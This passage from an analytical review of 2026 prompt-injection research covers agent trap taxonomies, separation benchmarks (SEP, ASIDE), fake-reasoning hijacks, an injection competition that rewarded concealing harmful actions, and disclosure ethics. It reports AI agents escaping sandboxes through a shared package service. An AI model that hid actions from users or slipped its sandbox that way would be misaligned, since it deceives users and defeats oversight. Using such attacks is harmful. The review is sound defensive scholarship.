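The proof is valid, but it leaves out how often the two situations occur and how harmful each mistake is. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 emails with such a claim, of which 990 are honest and 10 are not. It would leak ten schedules if it always sent them, and turn away 990 people with legitimate requests if it never did. Refusing is better only if a leak is more than 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. That might be true of a password but is probably false of a free afternoon, so the same theorem can support opposite policies for different data.

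The abstract claims that an adversary can always construct a context that makes a blocked flow look legitimate. The appendix makes a weaker claim, because more verification can distinguish a fabricated context from a real one. If an email to the assistant quotes a message from the user, the harness could look for that message in the user's sent mail. The attacker could then claim that the user agreed by phone, which the harness can't check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that attackers can invent new claims without limit, while each check covers only some of them. This seems right as a general tendency, but a reviewer should still ask for an example of a claim that the particular agent can't check.

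The assistant could also ask the user before it sends anything. This settles most doubtful cases but takes up the user's attention. The researchers' argument is mainly about fully autonomous agents, which can't ask a user.

In the proof, an agent is a rule that assigns a probability of acting to each thing it might observe, with no mention of transformers or even computers. A human secretary who reads that the boss has agreed to something faces the same trade-off. The secretary can phone the boss, but that is a form of verification that an AI assistant could also have. The argument therefore applies to any agent, human or not, that acts for someone else on claims it can't check.

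This affects how sensitive the argument is. Fraudsters have long made false claims of authority to people, so they would learn little from the theorem. They would learn more from the experiments, which show which kinds of false claim models accept and that an email written for one model often works on another.

### Two classifications built from the agent's design

A researcher can also go through an agent part by part and ask how an attacker could exploit each one. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *AI Agent Traps* (2026), a paper about content planted online to exploit visiting agents. They name six types of trap, according to the part of the agent's operation that each one targets. Applied to the email assistant, they look like this:

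| Type of trap | Target | Example in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Text in an email that the model reads but the user can't see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted wording that distorts a summary |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | A planted calendar entry that a search brings up weeks later |
| Behavioural control | Action | An email that causes an unauthorized message |
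| Systemic | Many agents at once | One email that sets off thousands of assistants in the same way |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising | A draft that the user is likely to approve without reading closely |

The researchers derived mainly the six headings from the agent's design. Most of the evidence under them comes from attacks other people had already carried out. For content injection, they cite Verma and Yadav, who hid instructions in the code of 280 web pages and changed the resulting summaries in 15% to 29% of cases. For behavioural control, they cite Triedman and colleagues, who got multi-agent systems to run an attacker's code in 58% to 90% of attempts, depending on the software coordinating the agents.

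The systemic type is more speculative. It relies heavily on game theory and on events such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and amplified a fall in the market. The reasoning is that agents built on similar models will react to the same signal in similar ways, so one false report could trigger many of them at once. This inference is based on the agents' similarity and doesn't involve attention or embeddings.

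The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin as writing on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as "more theoretical". Both statements can be true if one demonstration per type is enough to support Franklin's claim. For example, Gu and colleagues showed an adversarial image spreading from agent to agent until it had affected almost all of them. But that doesn't show that an attacker could make agents collude on prices, which the paper lists under the same heading, so the evidence is best judged separately for each subtype.

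The six types as a whole are hard to falsify. They cover everything from the agent's input to its human supervisor, so almost any attack will fit somewhere, and Franklin and colleagues accept that some fit in more than one place. The subtypes are easier to test. If competing pricing agents never used a planted public signal to keep prices high, that would count against the prediction about collusion. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) has since turned four of the six types into tests, though each test covers only one or two of a type's subtypes. Its existing categories covered the other two types, which suggests that those headings added little that was new to its authors.

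In *Import AI 453*, a newsletter issue that discusses the paper, Clark (2026) compares agents to his toddler, who is safe with family but easy for a stranger to mislead. He concludes that protecting agents will depend on their surroundings as well as their own good sense. The comparison also shows that little of the classification is specific to transformers.

In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what the rest of the agent adds. They ran the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, inside eight agent designs. Each agent worked through 91 research questions while the researchers introduced attacks gradually over several turns. The 14 attack classes covered planning, memory, retrieval, tools and delegating tasks to other agents. They counted an attack as a break only if the agent's log contained a violation, such as a forbidden tool call, an action taken on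 the instructions of someone without authority, or a wrong answer traceable to planted material.

The average break rate across the attack classes that applied ranged from 0.29 for LangGraph to 0.51 for AutoGPT. Since both ran the same model, the gap must come from the software around it or from how the researchers configured that software. The highest rate for a single class was 0.62, for "denial of wallet", in which an attacker gets the agent to run up costs. Next were authorization confusion, in which the agent acts on the wrong party's authority, at 0.54, retrieval poisoning at 0.47, and manipulation of the agent's planning at 0.44. Direct and indirect prompt injection were both below 0.20.

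The ranking of classes is doubtful, however, because the paper's figures conflict. The paper marks all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection, which requires a break rate of at least 0.30. Eight rates of 0.30 or more can't average less than 0.20. For authorization confusion, only one design has the mark, so the other seven should be below 0.30. Even if the marked design broke every time, the average over all eight would be less than (1 + 7 × 0.30) ÷ 8, or about 0.39, yet the paper reports 0.54. The average may leave some designs out, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

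The experiments where Puppala and colleagues changed one feature at a time are more informative, if the underlying data are sound. When they switched off persistent memory in two designs, breaks from retrieval poisoning and planning manipulation fell by up to 35%. When they loosened settings such as budgets and tool permissions, denial of wallet rose from 0.58 to 0.81 (the paper gives the starting rate as 0.62 elsewhere) and abuse of code execution rose from 0.22 to 0.49, but retrieval poisoning and planning manipulation changed by less than 0.10. So an operator can probably reduce some classes of attack with a spending limit or narrower permissions, while others need changes to how the agent handles what it reads and remembers.

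Puppala and colleagues tie each of their 14 attack classes to an earlier publication, so they collected the classes more than they derived them. They themselves match each class to a boundary between trusted and untrusted parts of the agent, and predict that exposure depends on how the design handles that boundary. This prediction is easier to refute than the six types of trap, since it would count against it if removing memory left the memory-related breaks unchanged, or if a different model reversed the order of the designs. They repeated some of the experiments with a second model and report that the order held, but they give no figures.

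### Limiting what a successful injection can do

Suppose a stranger's email has completely taken over the model in the email assistant. With the same model and the same email, what the stranger can get depends on the rest of the agent. If the harness lets the model send anything to anyone, the stranger can get the whole calendar. If the sending tool can only report which hours are free, the stranger learns only that. If every message waits for the user's approval, the stranger gets nothing unless the user approves a message by mistake.

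*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security firms, recommends treating the model as an operating system treats a program it doesn't trust. The model may request any action, but a separate component, the reference monitor, checks each request against an explicit policy before anything happens. The agent should have only the permissions its task needs (least privilege), and no route to a protected resource should bypass the monitor (complete mediation). The system should also track where sensitive data goes after the agent reads it, because permission to read a calendar doesn't include sending it to a stranger.

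The researchers analyze eleven real attacks on agents and find that data flowed where it shouldn't have in every one. In one case, a coding agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could contact outside servers, but its developers had exempted one that could send secrets out. The pattern across all eleven attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because any attack that leaks data violates a rule against leaks. Designers need to know whether someone could have written and enforced a suitable rule in advance without blocking useful work. The researchers list that as an open problem, because users state their wishes in ordinary language and their tasks change along the way.

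Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare the model to a computer user who might fall for a phishing email. An operating system should stay secure whatever its users do, and they want an agent's harness to stay secure whatever the model does. All four of the popular open-source agents they examined put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. All four also enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so an attacker who compromises that code may also get past the permissions. Some of the agents' security rules were only text in the prompt, which later text can override. But one agent, NemoClaw, ran entirely inside a sandbox that filtered its network traffic, so current agents can have some of the protections expected of an operating system.

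A reference monitor faces the same trade-off that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe, because it too must decide from what it can observe. If it can't determine whether the user agreed to share the schedule, it will sometimes wrongly allow the sharing or wrongly block it. It does add predictability, because it can refuse by default and an email can't change its rule. It can also refer the decision to the user, although Pirch and colleagues warn that people who see too many approval requests start to accept them without thinking.

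The most serious objection to relying on outside controls is that a capable agent may find a way around them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal training and evaluation. The agents ran in separate sandboxes with restricted network access, but they shared a service for downloading software packages. They used it to communicate with one another and reach the internet, with no outside attacker directing them. The paper argues that this was a failure to apply the principles fully, since the shared service gave the agents a route that the restrictions didn't cover. That reading is fair, but the incident also shows how hard complete mediation is in practice, even for a leading AI company.

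## Testing whether the predicted attacks occur

Researchers already knew the four attack classes that Pant and colleagues list, so another successful attack from one of these classes is weak evidence for the reasoning behind the list. Testing whether the architecture causes the attacks requires an experiment whose results could contradict that explanation.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose an author infers from the design of the email assistant that strangers' emails will sometimes make it send unauthorized messages. Before anyone tries such emails, the author should write down the prediction and which result would count against it, because it is easy to find an explanation for an attack that has already worked. The test also needs a second assistant that lacks the feature the author blames but has the same training data, tools and instructions. If the emails make both assistants send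 unauthorized messages equally often, that feature probably isn't the cause.

Many predictions about attacks can't be refuted by testing. "Some email will work" is one, because however many emails fail, the next might succeed. If 1,000 emails drawn at random from a collection all fail, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of that collection would succeed, and an attacker can write emails that aren't in it. Testing can't refute the theorem's conclusion that nobody can guarantee protection either, since no number of blocked attacks amounts to a guarantee. A testable prediction needs to specify a rate or a comparison. For example, the author might predict that separating strangers' text from the operator's instructions will at least halve the number of unauthorized messages.

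### The measurements that came with the theorem

Pant and colleagues say that their theorem needs no empirical support, but they offer some measurements to connect it to real models. They first compared the vocabulary of leaked system prompts, collected from four public repositories, with that of 50,000 user messages from UltraChat, a dataset of conversations. With Mistral's tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the user messages. The share was 65.7% with Llama 3.1's tokenizer and 61.5% with Qwen 2.5's.

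This could hardly have come out otherwise, because any two large collections of ordinary text have most of their common words in common. A low figure wouldn't have reassured a defender either, since an attacker can type words that the users in the dataset never did. The figure would also be the same for a model that gave each token two embeddings, one for instructions and one for data, so it reveals nothing about the design that the theorem blames. (The paper also reports the share of all tokens in either collection that occur in both, and attributes its lower values for larger vocabularies to specialized tokens found in neither collection. Such tokens don't enter that calculation at all.)

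The next measurement concerns hidden states, the numbers a model computes for each position at each layer. The proof assumes that the hidden states of trusted and untrusted text overlap. To support this, the researchers ran 300 system prompts and 300 user messages through Llama 3.1 8B, averaged the hidden states over each text, and compared the two groups using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD starts from a similarity score for any two points, which is 1 if they are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart. Its square is:

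MMD² = average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

The result was 0.606 at the embedding layer, 0.908 at layer 8, 0.885 at layer 16, 0.805 at layer 24 and 0.755 at layer 31, the last layer. Pant and colleagues conclude that the two groups overlap substantially at every layer, and that the model partly separates them in the early layers but cannot maintain that separation.

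MMD can't show whether the two groups overlap, because it depends on how far apart they are, and groups can be close together without overlapping. Suppose every system prompt produced one hidden state and every user message produced a slightly different one. A classifier could tell the groups apart every time. The similarity within each group would be 1. If the similarity between the groups were 0.607, MMD² would be 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.786, and MMD would be about 0.89. That is almost exactly the paper's value for layer 16, even though these groups don't overlap. The paper scales its similarity score by the median distance between samples, and under one common version of that rule, any two tight, well-separated groups of equal size would score about 0.89. Moving the two points closer together gives the paper's other, lower values. The provenance formula in the proof uses total variation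 distance, which would be 1 in all these cases.

The choice of texts is another problem, because system prompts mostly set out rules for an assistant, while chat messages mostly make requests. A model that represented topic and style but not provenance would still produce different hidden states for the two groups. The measured distances therefore reflect both provenance and content, and the paper can't show how much each contributes. Isolating provenance would require presenting the same passage once as the developer's and once as the user's.

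The last experiment tested the models' behavior. The researchers wrote a system prompt for a financial service, with strict rules on what to refuse, and combined an ordinary investment question with each of five known injection techniques. They tried these on Llama 3.1 8B and on Mistral 7B, which has had less safety training. Both models refused all five, so the experiment didn't confirm that the attacks occur. But ten refusals are little evidence of how secure the models are. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of success, all ten would still fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

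Although the models didn't comply with the injected text, Pant and colleagues count the experiment as support for their thesis because the text changed the length, caution and framing of the answers. Almost any added text would do that, and they concede that such changes don't violate their security property. They would presumably have counted compliance as support too. They also argue that Llama's resistance must come from training, since its vocabulary and hidden-state measurements are identical to Mistral's. But the vocabulary figures differ (65.7% and 82.3%), the paper reports hidden-state measurements only for Llama, and the two models behaved alike, so there was no difference in resistance to explain.

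They also cite "abliteration", in which people who have a model's weights edit them to remove much of its tendency to refuse. This suggests that refusal relies on the same mechanisms as everything else the model does. It doesn't test prompt injection, though, because the attacker edits the weights instead of putting instructions in text the model reads.

### Measuring separation from a model's answers

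In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) compared models' outputs when the same text appeared in the instructions and when it appeared in the data. Their benchmark, SEP, has 9,160 items, each with a task, some data for the task and a "probe", a short unrelated request with a one-word answer. In one item, the task is to judge whether a product review is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. A model should answer the probe when it comes with the instructions and ignore it when it comes with the data. If the output contains the word "murder", the model has almost certainly answered the probe.

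The SEP score considers only the probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions, and asks how many of those it leaves unanswered when they are in the data:

SEP score = probes answered in the instructions but not in the data ÷ probes answered in the instructions

If a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they appear as instructions, and 60 of those 80 when they appear as data, its score is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. The researchers also report utility, the share of all probes the model answers when they appear as instructions, which here is 80%. They need both numbers because a model too weak to do two things at once will leave many probes in the data unanswered even if it does not distinguish data from instructions.

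Without countermeasures, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. Larger and newer models did no better than smaller ones, and the top scorer, Gemma-2B, had a utility of only 36.7%. The test was somewhat unfair because it put the data in the user's message, where developers train models to follow requests. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

The size of the improvement is more relevant today, because it came without any change to the architecture. GPT-4's score rose from 20.8% to 95.3% when the prompt marked which part was data and told the model not to follow instructions in it, although GPT-4 was also used to help write the benchmark, which may have given it an advantage. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. Models with a standard architecture can therefore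 confuse data with instructions at very different rates. None of these methods removed the problem, though. Even at 95.3%, GPT-4 answered roughly 400 probes that it should have treated as data.

Zverev and colleagues suggested that a real solution would probably need something new, perhaps in the architecture, which is a prediction others could test.

### Changing the architecture and keeping the training

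*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), whose team included three of the SEP researchers, gives each token a different embedding depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data. The surrounding software labels each piece of text, for instance marking every incoming email as data, so a sender can't change the label through what they write. For each data token, the model splits the usual embedding, a list of numbers, into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, turning (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁). The rotation is fixed, so it adds nothing for the model to learn. Everything after the embedding layer, including attention, works as before.

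The researchers took six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained three versions of each on the same 51,800 examples of ordinary instruction-following. The first version had the standard architecture, with marker tokens and a prompt saying which part was data. The second used ISE, an earlier design that adds a learned offset to data embeddings. The third used ASIDE. The examples included no attacks, so any difference in security should come from the design. (The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate separately for each version, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.)

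SEP scores were between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points higher with ASIDE than with the standard design, mostly with little change in utility. The researchers then tried two sets of indirect injections, BIPIA and StruQ. These are the average success rates over the six models, with the ISE averages calculated from the paper's figures for each model:

| Attack set | Standard | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
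| BIPIA, attacks in text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, attacks in code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attack after the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, attack before and after the data | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

ISE also gives instructions and data different embeddings, but it made almost no difference or made things worse, so an improvement with ASIDE was not guaranteed. ASIDE didn't help everywhere. Attacks in code worked slightly more often on Llama 2 13B with ASIDE (17.3%) than without it (14.8%), and much of the improvement on StruQ came from two of the six models. Against direct injections, ASIDE lowered the attack success rate by around nine percentage points on two benchmarks and by 2.7 on a third, and made no difference on a fourth.

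To see why the designs differed, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell instruction tokens from data tokens using the hidden states. With both ASIDE and ISE, the classifiers were 100% accurate at the embedding layer. In later layers, accuracy fell to about the standard model's level with ISE but stayed higher with ASIDE. This longer-lasting information may not be the only reason for ASIDE's lower attack rates. The results also support the earlier point that recovering provenance isn't enough, since a model can start with perfect information about provenance and still follow a stranger's instructions.

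The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on the trained ASIDE model. The researchers took 1,000 SEP items with the probe in the data and switched only the probe's tokens from data embeddings to instruction embeddings. The model then answered the probe almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the embedding itself affects whether the model obeys.

Zverev and colleagues formed their hypothesis before the experiment, compared models that differed mainly in architecture, and could have been proved wrong by the result. This is the closest to a fair test of any study discussed here. It supports the claim that one kind of architectural separation reduces successful injections in small models, in a single exchange with no tools. The study did not include attacks designed specifically to beat ASIDE, so a determined attacker might do better than these figures suggest. The attacks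 that still succeeded are what one would expect from a design that changes the embeddings but still lets untrusted text reach the control decisions.

### Whether internal signals predict success

Two years after SEP, Ye and colleagues ran the kind of comparison missing from Pant and colleagues' work on hidden states. They took ordinary web text and wrapped each passage in markers for five roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer and tool output. They trained a classifier to identify the role from the hidden states. Since the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could learn only how the markers changed the hidden states. They define a text's "Userness" as the probability that the classifier assigns to the user role.

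They next applied the classifier to text whose style and markers disagreed. They marked the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output and measured four open models. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, whereas it should have dropped to around zero if the markers decided how the models represented the text. In a smaller example, text in the style of a model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with none and 85% with user markers. The classifier had never trained on differences in style, so style and markers must produce much the same internal signal in these models, with style usually the stronger.

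This led to the prediction that an agent should obey an injected command more often the more the command registers as the user's. To test this, the researchers put one fixed command to leak a file into 212 different framings and hid each in a web page that the agent had to summarize. Some framings stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success among framings that claimed the same role, so the claimed role alone didn't explain the difference. The researchers could measure Userness before the agent produced any words, which could make it useful as a warning signal.

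The result could easily have been different, since the models might have recognized the source correctly and obeyed anyway. But it doesn't prove that the internal signal causes the obedience, because a framing that raises Userness might also make the command more persuasive in some other way. To rule that out, researchers would have to change the internal signal directly without changing the words, as ASIDE did with its embedding switch.

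The theory also suggested an attack. If models identify their own reasoning by its style, then text someone else writes in that style should have the same authority as the model's own conclusions. Ye and colleagues tested this on six models that resist standard attacks. Imitated reasoning got the models to comply with about 60% of a set of harmful requests, and it worked nearly as well when its stated justification was absurd. When the researchers kept the argument but rewrote it in a neutral style, success fell from 61% to 10%. Imitated reasoning also hijacked agents 56% to 70% of the time, while an ordinary injection worked at most 2% of the time on all but one of the models. This is closer to deriving a new class from a mechanism than anything in Pant and colleagues' paper. However, others had already attacked models through their reasoning, and Ye and colleagues published the prediction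 in the same paper as its confirmation, so readers can't check which came first.

Ye and colleagues call the failure structural, but every model they tested had the usual architecture and the usual kind of training, and either could be responsible for the overlap between style and markers. ASIDE suggests that architecture is partly responsible, since changing it reduced attacks without any training against them. The differences between commercial models are relevant to whether better training could do as much in a standard model.

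### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, the participant controlled part of something the agent would read, such as an email or a code file. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing it in the final reply to the user. Excluding duplicates, participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

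Attacks succeeded against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5% of about 19,600. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main-round scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. An attack counted only if the model also concealed it, which lowers these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those.

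As far as anyone outside the companies knows, all 13 models are transformers that read instructions and outside text in one context. If so, the property that Pant and colleagues blame was the same in every model, and it can't explain why one failed 17 times as often as another. Every model failed, as we would expect if the architectural argument were right. But this is weak evidence for the argument, because there was no model that keeps instructions and outside text separate for comparison, and many people would have predicted the failures from experience alone.

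Dziemian and colleagues attribute the spread in attack rates mainly to model family and training. General ability explains little of it. The correlation between a model's score on a test of difficult science questions and its attack rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, but their attack rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Training is the most plausible explanation for the rest, but the competition didn't isolate it. The models also differed in size and sometimes in whether they reasoned before answering, and companies may run filters that outsiders can't see. Participants chose which models to attack, though the models had randomized names, and a few skilled people found a large share of the successful attacks. But most models attracted 130 to 160 attackers, so uneven attention probably doesn't explain a 17-fold difference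 in attack rates.

For an operator, the difference between 0.5% and 8.5% is large if attackers get one try and much smaller if they get many. If each attempt were independent, 100 attempts at 0.5% would give about a 39% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts at 8.5% would make success nearly certain. Real attempts aren't independent, but successes in the competition did accumulate roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. The rates also come from conditions that favored attackers, who could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the rates are not a ranking of the models now on sale.

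The researchers also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that the models share a weakness. The paper's abstract points to the architecture as the source, while its results section gives training to follow instructions as an example of what the models have in common. The models share both, so the data can't separate the two explanations. Many attacks also failed when replayed on the model they had beaten, so a single success or failure is a poor measure of whether an attack works.

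Replays can also exaggerate a newer model's robustness. In the replays, 16% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this difference is probably real improvement, but Gemini 3 Pro also had an easier test, because the collection included attacks that participants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

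The competition also provides outside evidence about Ye and colleagues' attack. Fake reasoning was the most successful of the 27 strategies that the organizers identified, and it was among the most effective against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open models alike. So the class occurs outside the experiment designed for it. But attempts that used it succeeded only 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts and 56% to 70% in Ye and colleagues' own test on agents. The competition used different models, mostly with their reasoning switched off, and required attackers to hide what they had done. Researchers may predict a class correctly but still be badly wrong about how often it will work elsewhere.

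### Predictions that future attacks could test

The four attacks on agents that Constantin described took place in July 2026, a month after Pant and colleagues' paper. They show that attacks of this kind occur in real products, but they are much weaker as a test of the theory. Constantin traced them to one flaw only after they had succeeded, and nobody counted the failed attempts or tried the same attacks on an agent with a different design. Indirect injection was also an established class by then, so more of it in July was likely under almost any theory.

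Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's May 2026 forecast that attackers will turn to claims the agent can't check is more useful, because it describes a change that may not have happened yet. Dziemian and colleagues already sort attacks by strategy and plan to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models. If the forecast is right, uncheckable claims should make up a growing share of successful attacks, especially against the most resistant models. If fake markers and fake reasoning still dominate after several rounds, that would count against the forecast.

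The same competition could test the architectural argument if it included a matched pair of models, one with a standard design and one with a separated design, trained on the same data and placed in the same harness. Participants would need to know how each design worked and have equal time to attack each model. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the attack success rate from 3% to 1% would require about 760 independent attempts on each model, and more in practice because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. That is a small fraction of the attempts the 2026 competition collected. The organizers should also record how many legitimate tasks each model completes, because a model could do well on security simply by ignoring all its email.

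## What research-ethics rules ask of the author

An author whose predicted attack has worked in tests knows how to harm the people who use certain agents, and publishing the paper will give readers the same knowledge. Security researchers have developed norms for this situation, though mostly for bugs in particular products.

### How coordinated disclosure became the norm

*On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) traces the rise of full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw without telling the vendor first, to the early 2000s. Vendors at the time often stalled researchers who reported flaws privately, and some threatened to sue. Publishing at once pressured the vendor, but it also revealed the flaw to attackers before users had a fix. The alternative, coordinated disclosure, was originally called "responsible disclosure", but the industry dropped that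 name because it implied that any other approach was irresponsible.

Vendors can abuse coordinated disclosure by never finishing the fix, so many researchers now set deadlines. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software, adopted a "90+30" policy in 2021. The vendor has 90 days to release a fix, and Project Zero then waits another 30 days before publishing the details. It gives vendors 14 extra days on request, but only seven days in total if attackers are already using the flaw. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, gives them 120 days.

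Suppose an author reports on 1 January that a stranger's email can make an email assistant send out its user's calendar. If the operator releases a fix on 20 March, the 30 days run until 19 April, which gives users time to install it. If the operator can only block the attack wordings it has seen, the author can still publish when the 90 days end, but users have no real fix to install.

Happe and Cito observe that people in the security industry routinely publish tools that automate a whole technique, such as SQL injection, but exploits for particular flaws often go through a disclosure process first. An attack class is more like a technique than an exploit, which is an argument for publishing it openly. That argument is weaker for prompt injection, which, unlike SQL injection, has no complete fix.

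### The Menlo Report

A deadline settles when to publish but not whether to. On that question, many security researchers start from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computer research. USENIX, an association that runs one of the main security conferences, recommends considering its four principles for each person or group the research affects:

- Beneficence involves weighing harms against benefits. A paper on the email assistant could help operators who redesign their products and harm the users of those who don't.
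- Respect for Persons protects people's rights and choices. Testing an attack on a stranger's real mailbox without consent would violate it even if nothing leaked.
- Justice concerns who bears the risks and who benefits. A large company may be able to rebuild its assistant quickly, while a small company's customers remain exposed.
- Respect for Law and Public Interest covers obeying the law and being open about what the researchers did.

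These principles can conflict. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) retells a thought experiment by Kohno and colleagues in which researchers find a flaw in an implanted medical device whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing the flaw would respect the patients' right to know but worry them about something nobody will repair. Users of a flawed email assistant are in a better position because they can disconnect it from their mail, which strengthens the case for telling them even when no fix exists.

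### What the conferences require

For its August 2026 symposium, USENIX required every paper to include an ethics appendix of up to one page. By default, authors had to identify everyone whom the research or its publication might affect, including companies, society and the research team. They had to describe possible harms, including violations of rights that cause no tangible damage, and explain which harms they had reduced and which remained. They also had to justify doing the research and, separately, publishing it. USENIX told authors and reviewers that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it.

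USENIX also told authors not to choose a conclusion and then look for an ethical argument to support it, and not to assume that what was acceptable in a similar earlier paper is acceptable in theirs. Approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks research on human subjects, isn't enough, because USENIX doesn't expect such boards to understand security research well. CCS, another major security conference, adopted the USENIX policy for 2026.

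*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) covers only the first step, identifying everyone affected, because that step is hard enough to need its own guide. It connects the list of people affected to the research method. A purely theoretical analysis involves no live system or participants, so nearly everyone on its list will be someone whom publication might affect.

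USENIX expected authors to report vulnerabilities as soon as they found them, unless they had strong reasons for a different timeline. Attackers may find the same flaw independently, so silence can also leave users exposed. Authors risked rejection if they hadn't reported a vulnerability before submitting and had no convincing ethical argument for the delay. For widespread flaws, USENIX suggested going through an organization that coordinates disclosure, such as the American cybersecurity agency CISA.

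The 2026 rules also required authors to share their code and data, but allowed exceptions, such as to keep attackers from using a method before defenses are in place. Authors had to explain anything they left out. They could request an embargo on an accepted paper, but USENIX released all embargoed papers when the symposium opened on 12 August.

USENIX made the ethics appendix optional in its preliminary call for 2027, but strongly encourages authors to include one. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper and may reject one on those grounds. The organizers expect established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis, and want authors and reviewers to concentrate on new or substantial risks. A paper that predicts an unfamiliar attack class would probably raise such risks, so its author should write the appendix anyway. USENIX also asks authors to show reviewers, where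 possible, any material they plan to withhold from the public.

In the Code of Ethics in its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors who expose a vulnerability in a system to follow the owners' disclosure procedures. Authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. They should also give enough information for others to reproduce their results, which may conflict with withholding attack prompts. There is no conflict for a theorem, because readers can check the proof without the prompts, but a measured attack success rate is harder to reproduce without them.

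NeurIPS (2026) describes its ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive. Ethics reviewers advise the program committee and suggest ways to reduce harm, and the committee rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. In past cases, the committee gave authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. At NeurIPS, the prospect of rejection is therefore probably a weaker incentive to notify vendors than at USENIX, which explicitly warned that it might reject papers if their authors failed to do so.

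None of these disclosure rules clearly covers a theoretical weakness that isn't tied to a particular product or victim. USENIX refers to "responsible parties" and NeurIPS to "system owners", so both assume that somebody owns or is responsible for the flawed system. Financial Cryptography and Data Security's *Ethics and Etiquette*, adapted for its 2026 conference from another conference's rules, counts design weaknesses in hardware as vulnerabilities, along with software flaws. That helps an author who finds a fault in a product's design rather than in any single line of code, but the author still needs a product to report on.

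The duty to consider harm applies even if no vulnerable product exists today, because USENIX's analysis extends to anyone whom publication may affect in the future. An author who has only a proof may therefore have nobody to notify, but must still consider what attackers could do with it. Once the author gets a real assistant to send an unauthorized message, the duty to notify also applies.

### What published papers report

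Lent and colleagues studied whether researchers in language technology security follow these norms. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language technology, for "security" combined with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". They selected 80 peer-reviewed papers, 60 published from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. For each, they recorded whether it discussed ethics, misuse and coordinated disclosure, and whether its code was available. They first checked the sections most likely to cover these topics, then searched the full text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company".

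A review of 80 papers found no discussion of ethics in 41 of them. About 37% mentioned possible misuse. No paper reported coordinated disclosure by its authors, even among those that studied commercial models. In 36% of cases, readers couldn't get the code because none was provided, the link was broken or the repository was empty. Researchers also disagreed about what counts as a risk. Some who proposed defenses wrote that nobody could misuse their work, while another team warned that attackers could study a defense to get around it.

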